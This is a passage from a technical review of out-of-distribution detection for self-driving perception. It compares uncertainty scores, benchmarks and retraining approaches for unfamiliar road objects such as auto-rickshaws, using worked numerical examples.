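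Dropout sampling was also slow. One pass through the labelling network took 150 milliseconds on Kendall and Gal's graphics card. They warn that taking 50 dropout samples often makes such a network 50 times slower, which would be 7.5 seconds per picture. Hardware has improved since, but a car would still need extra computation for the repeated passes.

### Known and unseen images with the same scores

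Li and colleagues looked for cases where such scores fail. The network from the theory section gave unseen dogs almost the same features as cats, but it still classified about 95% of test pictures from known classes correctly, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

The distance that failed to pick out the dogs was the Mahalanobis distance, which many OOD detectors use:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

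Here *h*(*x*) is the list of features for the picture, $\mu_c$ is the average list for known class *c*, and Σ describes how much the features of known pictures vary around those averages. Dividing by this variation makes a gap count for more in a feature that varies little. If the features vary independently, a gap of 1 adds 4 to the score where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 where it is 2. The rule still can't detect a difference between dogs and cats that the features don't capture.

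Three-class networks are easy to fault. For a harder test, Li and colleagues ran 14 classifiers of ImageNet's thousand classes on three collections of unseen images: textures, iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet pictures from outside the thousand classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of known images. At those thresholds, softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the unseen images as known across all models and collections.

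They also tried the entropy of the class probabilities and two scores that use the raw logits. The maximum logit is simply the highest one, and the energy score is

$$\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For a taxi with scores of 2, 0 and 1, the largest score is 2 and the log-sum-exp of the scores is 2.41. Subtracting 10 from every score lowers these values to −8 and −7.59 but leaves the softmax percentages unchanged. In principle, therefore, these two measures can identify an object that scores poorly on every class. In practice, each of the alternatives still accepted over 60% of unseen images on average.

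Some of the errors come from unseen images that produce confident predictions. On the "striped" class of the texture collection, every confidence-type score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing. The other errors come from known images that produce uncertain predictions. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects of several classes, and a classifier may reasonably divide its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and found that the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other known images. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to around 0.6.

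This second problem is smaller in a driving system because each box is supposed to hold one object. But a box around a motorcycle passing in front of a car contains parts of both, and the classifier's output may be as uncertain for that box as for an auto-rickshaw.

### How much error a better rule could remove

A distance rule may perform poorly because the features lack the necessary information or because the rule uses it badly. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known from unseen images using labeled features of both. They then tested it on images it hadn't trained on. No real detector could learn this way, because it would need examples of the unseen objects in advance. They use the oracle's remaining error to estimate how much error no feature-based method could remove.

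Li and colleagues added a rule between the ordinary distance rule and the oracle. It applies the Mahalanobis distance only to the combinations of features that work best for the particular unseen collection. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary rule has an AUROC of 0.70, the rule with chosen features 0.85, and the oracle 0.90. Of the total shortfall of 0.30, Li and colleagues would attribute 0.10 to features that don't distinguish the two groups, 0.15 to irrelevant features that obscure the useful ones, and 0.05 to other causes.

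Choosing the features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average across the four ImageNet models. For the two vision transformers (a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches), this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. Those networks therefore already contained much of the necessary information, but known images alone weren't enough to determine which features to use.

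The oracle's own error is not necessarily irreducible, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If the unseen objects formed a cluster surrounded by known ones, the oracle would do little better than guess, while a rule based on distance from the cluster's centre would separate them perfectly. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible method. With hundreds of features, a flat boundary can separate a great deal, so the oracle's error may be close to the irreducible error, but their experiment doesn't measure the difference.

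### Warning of errors instead of novelty

In all of these tests, a detector scores well by recognising that an image is new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should instead aim to reject wrong outputs, whether or not the input is new.

In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labeled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80.4% after they doubled the brightness factor. A monitor that flagged every brightened picture would detect the change perfectly but discard about four correct labels for each wrong one. An overturned truck raises the same problem, because "truck" is still the right label.

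The researchers worry more about the opposite failure, in which a novelty detector accepts an image that the classifier gets wrong. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unseen image and no known one, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. In 18 experiments with new classes, the median share was below 93%. The errors it missed were mistakes on known objects, which a novelty detector accepts by design.

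That percentage depends on how many unseen images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of known objects and all unseen objects wrong. With 1,000 of each, it makes 1,050 errors, and a perfect novelty detector misses 50 of them, or just under 5%. If only one object in a thousand is unseen, 100,000 objects include 100 unseen ones and about 5,000 errors on known ones, so the same detector misses 98% of the errors. The argument of Guérin and colleagues is therefore stronger on a road than in their own tests, at least if every error counts equally.

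Judging monitors by the classifier's errors, as Guérin and colleagues propose, excuses a missing alarm only when the classifier's label is correct. Suppose a driving system labels a street sweeper "truck" with 97% confidence. If the class covers only lorries, the sweeper is unseen and the label is wrong, so the monitor should reject it whether its job is to catch errors or unseen objects. Guérin and colleagues accept this, since a classifier can't be right about a class it doesn't have. If the class covers every large utility vehicle, "truck" is correct, and an alarm would only cause needless caution.

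It also gives the monitor no new information. As Guérin and colleagues point out, the methods are the same under both standards and only the scoring differs. A monitor that relies on softmax confidence receives 97% for the sweeper under either standard. Neither standard accounts for what the car does next. Labeling the sweeper a truck may be harmless while it moves steadily ahead, but more serious if the prediction software doesn't predict that a truck will stop and turn across the lane.

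Which detector comes out best depends on whether it is judged on spotting unfamiliar images or wrong predictions. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, scored 16 detectors on both tasks. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these additions. For one network on the ultrasound images, Mahalanobis distance was better than softmax confidence at spotting the annotations (AUROC 0.77 against 0.56) but worse at spotting wrong diagnoses (0.53 against 0.66).

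In Anthony and Kamnitsas's results, the mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout, the epistemic part of the entropy formula, barely responded to the additions. Its AUROCs for spotting them were between 0.50 and 0.56 across both kinds of image and both networks. To see why confidence-type scores did so badly, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the rulers and annotations out of 478 images and compared the outputs. In some cases the unfamiliar item had made the network more confident, possibly because it resembled a pattern that went with one diagnosis in the training data. Reported uncertainty can therefore fall when something new appears, even though it should rise. The figures don't carry over to auto-rickshaws, however, because a ruler beside a mole is a covariate shift and not a new class.

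Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of detector in sequence. When they rejected images first by distance and then by confidence, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer depended on the artefacts, but more images were rejected overall. For a car, each extra rejection might mean slowing down for something harmless. Li and colleagues found less benefit from combining detectors. Adding the two scores improved detection of textures for some models but brought no clear gain on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. They measured only the recognition of unseen images, so the two findings are compatible.

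### Recent results on a shared benchmark

Detectors are hard to compare across papers when each paper uses different unseen images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) addresses this with standard datasets and an evaluation program. The project's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, has six leaderboards. Two are "full-spectrum", meaning the known images include familiar classes under changed conditions, so a detector scores lower if it flags something like a truck in fog as unseen.

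For ImageNet, the benchmark has two "near" collections of unseen images, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three "far" ones (*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, 2026). The AUROCs below come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) and *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which test detectors on these collections. GEN is a score related to entropy, and Swin-T is a small vision transformer.

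| Unseen images | Softmax confidence, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | GEN, same classifier | Softmax confidence, Swin-T, *Vendi Novelty Scores* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Textures (far) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel's ten-year-old baseline trails GEN by only about four or five points on each collection. The differences between collections are larger, and SSB-hard is the hardest in all three columns.

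Rankings also change with the network and the unseen images. On Swin-T, the ASH method averaged 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), Mahalanobis distance on an older network, ResNet-50, scored 0.90 on textures and 0.64 on iNaturalist. Softmax confidence scored 0.82 and 0.88, so each method did better on one collection. An engineer who chose a detector from one set of results could therefore choose the wrong one for driving.

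Stronger classifiers do better. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) ran 21 detectors on a large model, EVA02-L, and the best reached 0.93 on SSB-hard. On the paper's own collection of 655 unseen images from ImageNet's validation set, the best result was 0.84. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they take the best detector for each collection after the scores are known, whereas a carmaker has to choose a detector before the unseen object appears.

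Some apparent failures occur because the test images contain known objects, and detectors are penalized for accepting them. The makers of NINCO drew 400 images from each of several older collections and removed any that contained an object from ImageNet's thousand classes. This left 208 images from SSB-hard and 151 from its easier counterpart, SSB-easy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that, on these cleaned samples, the best AUROC for EVA02-L rose from 0.93 to 0.94 on SSB-hard and from 0.92 to 0.99 on SSB-easy.

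Tests can also overstate how well a detector recognises unseen objects. Unseen images usually come from a different collection than the known ones, with different subjects, cameras and editing, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to this. Detectors have less opportunity to do this with the images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which share a source with the known ones. That might help explain the lower score on them, although they may simply resemble the known classes more closely.

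"Unseen" can also be inaccurate for large models. Li and colleagues tested some networks that had first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, which included the images in ImageNet-OOD. Their AUROC rose sharply, while their accuracy on known classes barely changed. This is evidence that seeing similar examples helps, but it doesn't count as detecting something new.

### From web photographs to the road

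Web photographs generally show their subject large and near the middle. An auto-rickshaw in traffic may occupy a few dozen pixels behind a bus, and the detector has to put a box around it before any of these scores can be computed. The experiments above give the classifier the whole image, so they don't cover objects that the detector misses.

A detector can also use the background to tell unseen pictures from known ones when all the known pictures are streets and the unseen ones are bedrooms or textures. These clues are missing on the road, where known and unseen vehicles share the same surroundings. The near collections are a better guide to performance on the road, and detectors score lowest on them.

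A benchmark threshold may also be impractical in traffic. If it accepts 95% of known objects, it wrongly flags the other 5% as unseen, so a car that passes 1,000 ordinary vehicles would raise about 50 false alarms, perhaps without meeting any unseen objects. Engineers could adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more unseen objects.

A self-driving car has some information that a single web photograph lacks, though. Its cameras capture the same object in many successive frames, often from a changing angle, and a label that flickers between "car" and "motorcycle" is a warning that the classifier may be wrong. Lidar or radar can confirm that something solid is there, regardless of how the classifier labels it. A benchmark of single photographs can't measure how much the extra frames or sensors would help. Successive frames of one object also look much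 alike, so a classifier that is confidently wrong in the first may well be wrong in all of them.

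## Experiments on road scenes

In a road-scene test, the unseen object takes up only part of an otherwise ordinary street, so an OOD detector can't score well just by flagging the whole image as unusual. Most of these tests use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or building to every pixel. The detector gives each pixel a strangeness score, and researchers compare the scores with hand-drawn outlines of the unseen objects. They usually train the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities with 19 classes.

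### Photographed, pasted and withheld objects

Researchers can put real objects on a road and photograph them, or paste cut-out objects into existing street scenes. They can also withhold a class by removing every picture that contains it from the training data and testing on those pictures.

An older shortcut was to take the unseen objects from a different image collection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on cropped pictures of road users and used ImageNet photographs as the unseen set. Here again, a detector can score well by recognising which collection a picture came from. Nitsch and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the ImageNet pictures may show cars.

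*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced more than 2,000 labelled frames of lost cargo and other small objects on roads. The frames come from the Stuttgart area and show 42 types of object, including toys and animals, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) count only nine types in the test part, whose 1,203 images come from 13 scenes. They also object that the dataset treats children and bicycles as anomalies. Cityscapes contains both, so a detector is penalised for correctly treating a child as familiar.

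In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) pasted objects from 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and boats, into Cityscapes photographs. They gave the objects random sizes and positions and adjusted them to match the look of the street. They also added artificial fog to some backgrounds, so that nobody could find the object by comparing the picture with the original. The 1,000 test images are secret, and a second set uses new objects from the web every three months. If the objects were public, a team could train a network to separate Cityscapes from those objects, and a high score would be little evidence that the network could detect others.

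Chan and colleagues built two datasets and keep the test labels secret. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web photographs from around the world, showing 26 kinds of object, such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles, that don't fit any Cityscapes class. For RoadObstacle21, researchers placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland, sometimes at night or in snow. An unseen object covers about 4% of the image on average in RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.1% in RoadObstacle21.

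| Test set | Images | Unseen objects | How researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test part | 1,203 | 9 kinds | Placed on roads |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12 classes | Pasted |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Lost and Found objects, without children and bicycles | Relabelled from Lost and Found |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 kinds | Web photographs |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 kinds | Placed on roads |
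| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 3 classes | Withheld from training |
| CODA | 1,500 | Over 30 categories | Selected from real driving scenes |

*CODA* (2022) tests object detectors, which draw boxes around objects rather than score pixels. Each scene contains about four unusual objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored at most 12.8% on mean average recall, which measures the share of objects found. A detector designed to find objects outside its class list also failed to identify them reliably.

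Pasting lets researchers add many objects with little effort, but a detector may respond to traces of the editing instead of to the object. Blum and colleagues included real Lost and Found images partly to expose detectors that do this. The problem also affects lidar. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting What Matters* that pasted laser points can differ in intensity from the points around them, which may bias the result.

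Staged objects have real shadows and reflections, and a detector that misses a crate on a real road has clearly failed. But researchers choose the objects, so the test can't show how often a car will meet them or how the detector will handle objects the researchers didn't think of. Hundreds of frames from a few scenes also provide much less independent evidence than the same number of frames from different scenes. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises older benchmarks for lacking variety and proposes a new one, ComsAmy, with more varied weather, scenes and objects. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't certify that a system is fit for the road.

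### One street, pixel by pixel

Chan and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, among other methods. It needs no examples of unseen objects. Each run gives every pixel a set of class probabilities, and the epistemic part of the entropy formula, computed across the runs, is the pixel's strangeness score.

Suppose a network with only three classes (road, pavement and car) processes a street twice. The figures are invented.

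| Pixel | Run 1: road, pavement, car | Run 2: road, pavement, car | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 98%, 1%, 1% | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.112 | 0 |
| Kerb between road and pavement | 60%, 39%, 1% | 40%, 59%, 1% | 0.742 | 0.020 |
| Crate in the lane | 20%, 10%, 70% | 70%, 10%, 20% | 0.949 | 0.147 |
| Side of an auto-rickshaw | 2%, 1%, 97% | 2%, 1%, 97% | 0.154 | 0 |

For the crate, the two runs average to 45% road, 10% pavement and 45% car, which has an entropy of 0.949. Each run has an entropy of 0.802, and the difference of 0.147 is the epistemic part. With a threshold of 0.1 on the epistemic part, the detector flags the crate but not the kerb. A threshold of 0.7 on total uncertainty would flag both. Neither threshold flags the auto-rickshaw, because both runs confidently label it a car.

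Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives a map of scores. To turn the map into flagged regions, Chan and colleagues by default pick the threshold that best balances missed pixels against false alarms on the test set itself. A car can't do this, because finding that threshold requires the correct outlines.

The benchmark then scores the regions by their overlap with the objects. If the crate covers 100 pixels and a flagged region covers 80 of them plus 40 pixels of road, the overlap is 80 out of a combined area of 140, or 57%. The crate counts as found if the required overlap is 50% but as missed if it is 60%, so Chan and colleagues average their results over requirements from 25% to 75%. Scoring by region also keeps one large nearby object from outweighing many small distant ones.

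The main measure for individual pixels is average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unseen objects, averaged over all thresholds. It suits road scenes better than AUROC because pixels on unseen objects are rare. If an image has a million pixels and 1,000 of them are on an unseen object, a detector that flags 900 of those and 1% of the rest may have an excellent AUROC. But it also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of the pixels it flags are correct.

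### Results from cameras

The table gives, in percent, Chan and colleagues' results for methods that don't use outlier examples. FPR@95 here is the share of known pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unseen ones. The figures for guessing follow from the share of unseen pixels in each dataset.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21, average precision | RoadAnomaly21, FPR@95 | RoadObstacle21, average precision | RoadObstacle21, FPR@95 |
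|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 14 | 95 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | not tested | 52.6 | 47.1 |

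Both methods that measure epistemic uncertainty, dropout and the ensemble, did badly. With a required overlap of 50%, dropout found 37 of the 262 unseen regions in RoadAnomaly21 and falsely flagged 1,391 others, about 14 per image. On RoadObstacle21 it found 13 of 388. It took nearly 20 seconds per image, compared with about one second for softmax confidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the dropout network scored 80% on the ordinary Cityscapes task, while the network used for softmax confidence scored 90%.

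Among methods trained without outlier examples, those that redraw the picture did best. Image resynthesis generates a street from the network's own labels and compares it with the photograph. If the network labels a cow "road", the generated picture shows road there, and the mismatch reveals the cow. Road inpainting erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and compares the result with the original. Both scored well below the best method trained with outlier examples, which reached about 85% average precision on each dataset.

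Embedding density estimates how common a pixel's features are in the training data, and its performance depends heavily on the test set. It reached 61.7% on a cleaned version of Lost and Found, more than twice the softmax result, but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Lost and Found uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes, whereas RoadObstacle21 has a wider range of road surfaces. A method that flags uncommon features may therefore flag an unfamiliar road surface, which is a covariate shift, instead of the obstacle.

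These scores are from the benchmark's launch in 2021, and the leaderboard has changed since. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on three of the benchmark's five measures, including FPR@95, but fourth on average precision.

### Epistemic uncertainty in lidar scans

Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner obtained much better results with lidar. They used SemanticKITTI, a collection of street scans with 19 known classes and an outlier class that they excluded from training. The outliers include rubbish bins, placards, animals and other uncommon street objects.

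The method first turns each scan into an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel holds a laser point's position, distance and reflected intensity, and a network computes 32 features for it. The model represents each known class as a mixture of two bell curves over these features. Ordinarily, it assigns a pixel to the class whose mixture has the highest density at that pixel's features.

The means and variances of the curves are themselves uncertain, because the model estimates them from a limited number of points. The hierarchical model therefore gives them a distribution of their own. For a single curve with variance σ², the mean follows

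$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0,\ \sigma^2/\kappa)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the best estimate and κ grows with the number of training points behind it. With a σ of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 if κ is 100 and 0.01 if κ is 10,000.

The method then computes epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the class votes from 20 sampled sets of curves. The entropy is 0 if all 20 votes are for "car", 0.20 if one of them is for another class, and 1.04 if 10 are for "car", 5 for "fence" and 5 for "vegetation".

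| Method | AUROC | Average precision | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.704 | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.736 | 13.7% | 75.9% |
| Ensemble | 0.730 | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Bell curves without sampling | 0.876 | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| Bell curves with 20 samples | 0.911 | 37.7% | 40.1% |

Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner attribute the improvement to epistemic uncertainty, but most of the rise in AUROC came from replacing the ensemble with one fixed set of bell curves, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Sampling the curves added a little over 3 more, though it accounted for about half of the gain in average precision. They also scored dropout and the ensemble by total entropy, because they regard the epistemic part as undefined for unseen objects. The table therefore doesn't show how well disagreement within the ensemble would have done.

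An FPR@95 of 40% is still far too high for a car, because a detector set to catch 95% of the outlier pixels would also flag two in every five pixels from known classes.

For their illustrations, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner instead flag the 5% of pixels with the highest epistemic uncertainty. They use a fixed share because finding the best threshold would require labelled unseen objects, which a working system normally lacks. The scores in the table don't depend on this choice. The rule would be unsuitable for driving if the car applied it to each scan, because it would always flag 5% of the pixels, even if the road was empty or an unseen object covered more than that.

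The votes can also agree even when an object lies far from every class's curves. An auto-rickshaw, for example, may be closer to "car" than to any other class in all 20 sets, which gives it an epistemic uncertainty of zero. By the contraction argument, more training points make such agreement more likely.

### The view from above

Planning software needs the positions of objects on the ground, so many driving systems combine their camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the area seen from above. Yu and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates for such maps in a benchmark presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Their networks turned six camera images into a grid of 200 by 200 cells and marked which cells contained vehicles.

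The unseen objects in nuScenes, a dataset of real streets in Boston and Singapore, were motorcycles, and all frames showing one were removed from the training data. In the driving simulator CARLA, the unseen objects were deer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across two network designs and two training losses, without any outlier examples.

| Method | Motorcycles, real streets | Deer, simulator |
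|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.584–0.728 | 0.693–0.813 |
| Energy score | 0.564–0.720 | 0.683–0.813 |
| Evidential network | 0.518–0.717 | 0.535–0.748 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.385–0.537 | 0.455–0.505 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 0.348–0.411 | 0.317–0.441 |

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of probabilities. Its epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the number of classes and the total evidence. With two classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 18 units of evidence.

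Dropout did worse than guessing (an AUROC below 0.5) in every case, and the ensemble did in most. Yu and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance between runs or ensemble members, so a score below 0.5 means the runs or members usually agreed more about a motorcycle than about a known part of the scene. Dropout's worst AUROC on motorcycles was 0.348, and treating agreement as the warning sign would have made it 0.652. One possible explanation is that the runs disagree most about distant or hidden parts of the map, while they all confidently classify a clearly visible motorcycle as background.

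Even the low AUROCs overstate how well the methods detect motorcycles, because motorcycles cover only about 0.02% of the test cells. No method had an average precision above 0.08%. Yet softmax entropy was good at finding the same networks' mistakes on known objects, with AUROCs between 0.909 and 0.949. A developer who checked only those mistakes could easily conclude that the uncertainty estimates worked.

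### Where the errors fall

False alarms tend to cluster along the borders between known objects. In Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner's examples, the ensemble missed a placard completely but flagged the borders between a pavement and vegetation and between a bicycle and the street. Total uncertainty is high at these borders for the same reason as at the kerb in the worked example.

Separating out the epistemic part reduced these errors but left others. The bell-curve method gave high scores to some known objects that are thin or that the network had misclassified, such as fences, poles and cyclists. Rare known classes are especially prone to high scores, because a class with few training points has a small κ and its curves vary more between samples. A cyclist may therefore score higher than an unknown object such as a rubbish bin.

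Yu and colleagues also found that their networks were unsure about familiar cells next to unfamiliar objects. Projecting a detector's output from the camera image onto the map increases this error. In one of their experiments, average precision for simulated animals fell from 47% in the images to 7% on the map. They suggest that the detector flagged too large an area around each animal, and that the change of perspective stretched it further.

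Low uncertainty scores on unseen objects are the more dangerous error. Blum and colleagues show a network labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence. Resemblance to a known class probably makes this error more likely, since in the object-detection tests on general photographs, the unseen objects most like known classes were most often given a known label. The bird's-eye-view results fit this pattern, with a lower best AUROC for motorcycles, which share wheels and lights with the known vehicles, than for deer, though one test used real streets and the other a simulator.

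### Scoring by danger

All these tests reward a detector for recognising that something is unfamiliar, but Taha and colleagues argue that a car needs to detect whether the object is in its way. They say a fallen object in the car's lane affects its next action, whatever the object is, while a distant unknown object often doesn't.

They replace the list of classes with two labels, harmful and harmless, and assign them using a danger zone in front of the car. Its depth in metres is

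$$\text{depth} = 2 \times \text{speed in m/s} + \text{minimum safe distance}$$

With a minimum distance of 5 metres, for example, the zone is 15 metres deep at 5 m/s and 35 metres deep at 15 m/s. It is about as wide as a lane and turns with the steering. An object counts as harmful if enough of its base overlaps the zone.

Taha and colleagues trained a detector on about 34,000 samples from CARLA, giving it a camera image, a lidar scan, the speed and the steering angle. They tested it on 11 kinds of object missing from the training data, including barrels, hay bales and cardboard boxes. For harmful unseen objects, the mean average precision was 0.65 if every unmatched box counted as a false alarm and 0.71 if those boxes were left out. For known harmful objects in the validation data, it was 0.79. For harmless unseen objects, it was 0.35 with the unmatched boxes counted and 0.73 without them,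 so the detector drew many boxes around harmless things in the background.

Its most common mistake was to call an object harmful one or two frames (at most 0.6 seconds) early. That seems much better than missing a barrel, and a detector that predicts only classes has no comparable way to err on the safe side.

However, the rule depends only on where an object is. A shopping bag and a barrel in the same place count as equally harmful, so the car would brake for both. An auto-rickshaw about to turn into the lane counts as harmless until it enters the zone. The training data included other static props, so the detector had already learned to find roughly similar objects. The whole test took place in a simulator. Taha and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on harmful and harmless labels can't be compared directly with the AUROCs of detectors that look for unfamiliar objects.

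In RoadObstacle21, anything on the road that the car can't drive over counts as an obstacle, whether or not the network knows its class. Chan and colleagues added this test partly because it is hard to decide what counts as unseen. They give the example of cars, vans and rickshaws, whose class boundaries are blurred.

### Unfamiliar vehicles

This blurred boundary makes unfamiliar vehicles hard to test. In RoadAnomaly21, annotators exclude ambiguous areas from scoring, so an auto-rickshaw may not count if they can't decide whether it is a kind of car. The dataset contains some unfamiliar vehicles, but its main scores combine them with animals and other objects. SemanticKITTI's outliers are mostly street furniture and similar things, and none of the 11 props in the simulator test is a vehicle.

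Some tests do withhold a type of vehicle from training. BDD-Anomaly withholds trains, motorcycles and bicycles, and *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* also uses a variant that withholds only trains and motorcycles. Yu and colleagues withhold motorcycles. These are all common vehicles that look quite different from cars. Withholding also works only for classes that someone has already labelled, and Taha and colleagues object that it makes the training data less varied.

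None of these benchmarks tests whether a detector can distinguish a wide range of unfamiliar vehicles from known vehicles that resemble them. Researchers could build such a test from existing data such as BMD-45, an Indian traffic dataset that labels auto-rickshaws. They could withhold that class, train a detector on the remaining vehicles and measure how often it mistakes an auto-rickshaw for a car.

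## Experiments that add the missing cases to training

The benchmarks above test models on objects missing from their training data. To check the other claim, that examples of an unseen object remove the uncertainty about it, researchers have to change the training data and retest the model. They can give the new kind of object its own class, add a general "other" class, train the model to give uncertain predictions on a collection of strange objects (outlier exposure), or pretrain it on a much broader set of images. These changes differ most in how they affect the model's response to kinds of objects that are still missing from training.

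| Change to training | What changes in the model | What it does for the next unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Own class for the new kind | One more output, trained on examples of that kind | Little, unless the next kind looks similar |
| General "other" class | One more output, trained on a mixture of leftovers | Helps if the next kind resembles the mixture |
| Outlier exposure | No new output, but the model learns to spread its probability on outliers | Raises uncertainty if the next kind shares features with the outliers |
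| Broad pretraining | More varied features, learned before the driving data | Often helps, and the kind may already be in the pretraining data |

### A class for the taxi

Engineers who want the three-class system to recognise auto-rickshaws can start with the fleet's driving recordings. They can't find the auto-rickshaws by searching for a label, because the system labelled each one as a car or a motorcycle, or didn't detect it. They need another method, such as selecting recordings from cities where auto-rickshaws are common.

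Annotators then draw the boxes, and they need a rule for borderline cases such as three-wheeled delivery vans. They also have to recheck the old training images, because any taxi left unlabelled there still trains the detector to treat taxis as background, and any taxi labelled "car" conflicts with the new class.

Retraining gives the last layer a fourth set of weights, so the softmax now covers four classes. If the taxi still scores 2 for car, 0 for truck and 1 for motorcycle, and scores 5 for the new class, the new class gets 93% of the probability. The engineers should retest on taxis from other streets and other days, not on more frames of the same taxis.

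These experiments also have to retest the older classes. All classes share the network's earlier layers, so training on auto-rickshaws alone shifts weights that the other classes depend on, and the network can forget those classes. The usual protection is to mix old examples with the new ones. Even without forgetting, the network can mistake older classes for the new one. If it labels 1% of 10,000 cars as auto-rickshaws, it reports 100 auto-rickshaws that don't exist, perhaps in a city with 20 real ones. An average over all classes can hide this damage, because with ten classes, a ten-point loss in one lowers the average by only one point.

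*M4World* (2026), a paper on generating driving video, measures a detector's performance on trucks hauling large trees before and after generated examples are added to its training data. The branches hide almost the whole truck body from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving logs contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. The researchers trained the detector on 50,000 real clips, then trained it again with 500 generated clips of these trucks added.

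| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Mean average precision on the regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 generated ones | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The added clips made up only 1% of the training set, but with them the detector found 69 of the 99 labelled boxes, up from one. The average for the regular objects didn't fall, although results for a single class could still have got worse.

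This is good evidence that adding examples to training can fix a detector's failure on a specific kind of object, but the test is narrow. If the 99 boxes come from real logs, they show only a handful of trucks, since one truck that stays in view for ten seconds gives about 100 boxes at ten frames a second. The detector may do much worse on a differently loaded truck. The tree-hauler is also a truck, so the detector didn't need a new class for it, though it would need one for the auto-rickshaw.

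The experiment also doesn't show how many examples a rare class needs. It compares 500 clips with none, so 50 might have done nearly as well. The answer probably depends as much on variety as number, because 500 clips of one taxi contain less information than 50 clips of 50 different taxis.

It also measures only how many trucks the detector finds, so although the detector's ignorance clearly shrank, we can't tell whether its reported epistemic uncertainty fell too. Kendall and Gal's experiment also left this question open.

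### Choosing what to label

People can't find rare objects by watching the recordings when hundreds of thousands of hours contain fewer than five clips of them. In active learning, engineers instead run the model over unlabelled logs, rank the objects by the model's uncertainty, and send the most uncertain ones to annotators. They then retrain the model on the new labels and repeat.

Suppose the logs contain three auto-rickshaws, and the annotators have time for everything with an entropy above 0.8.

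| Model's output: car, truck, motorcycle | Entropy | Sent to annotators? |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 25%, 35% | 1.08 | Yes |
| 66.5%, 9%, 24.5% | 0.83 | Yes |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.11 | No |

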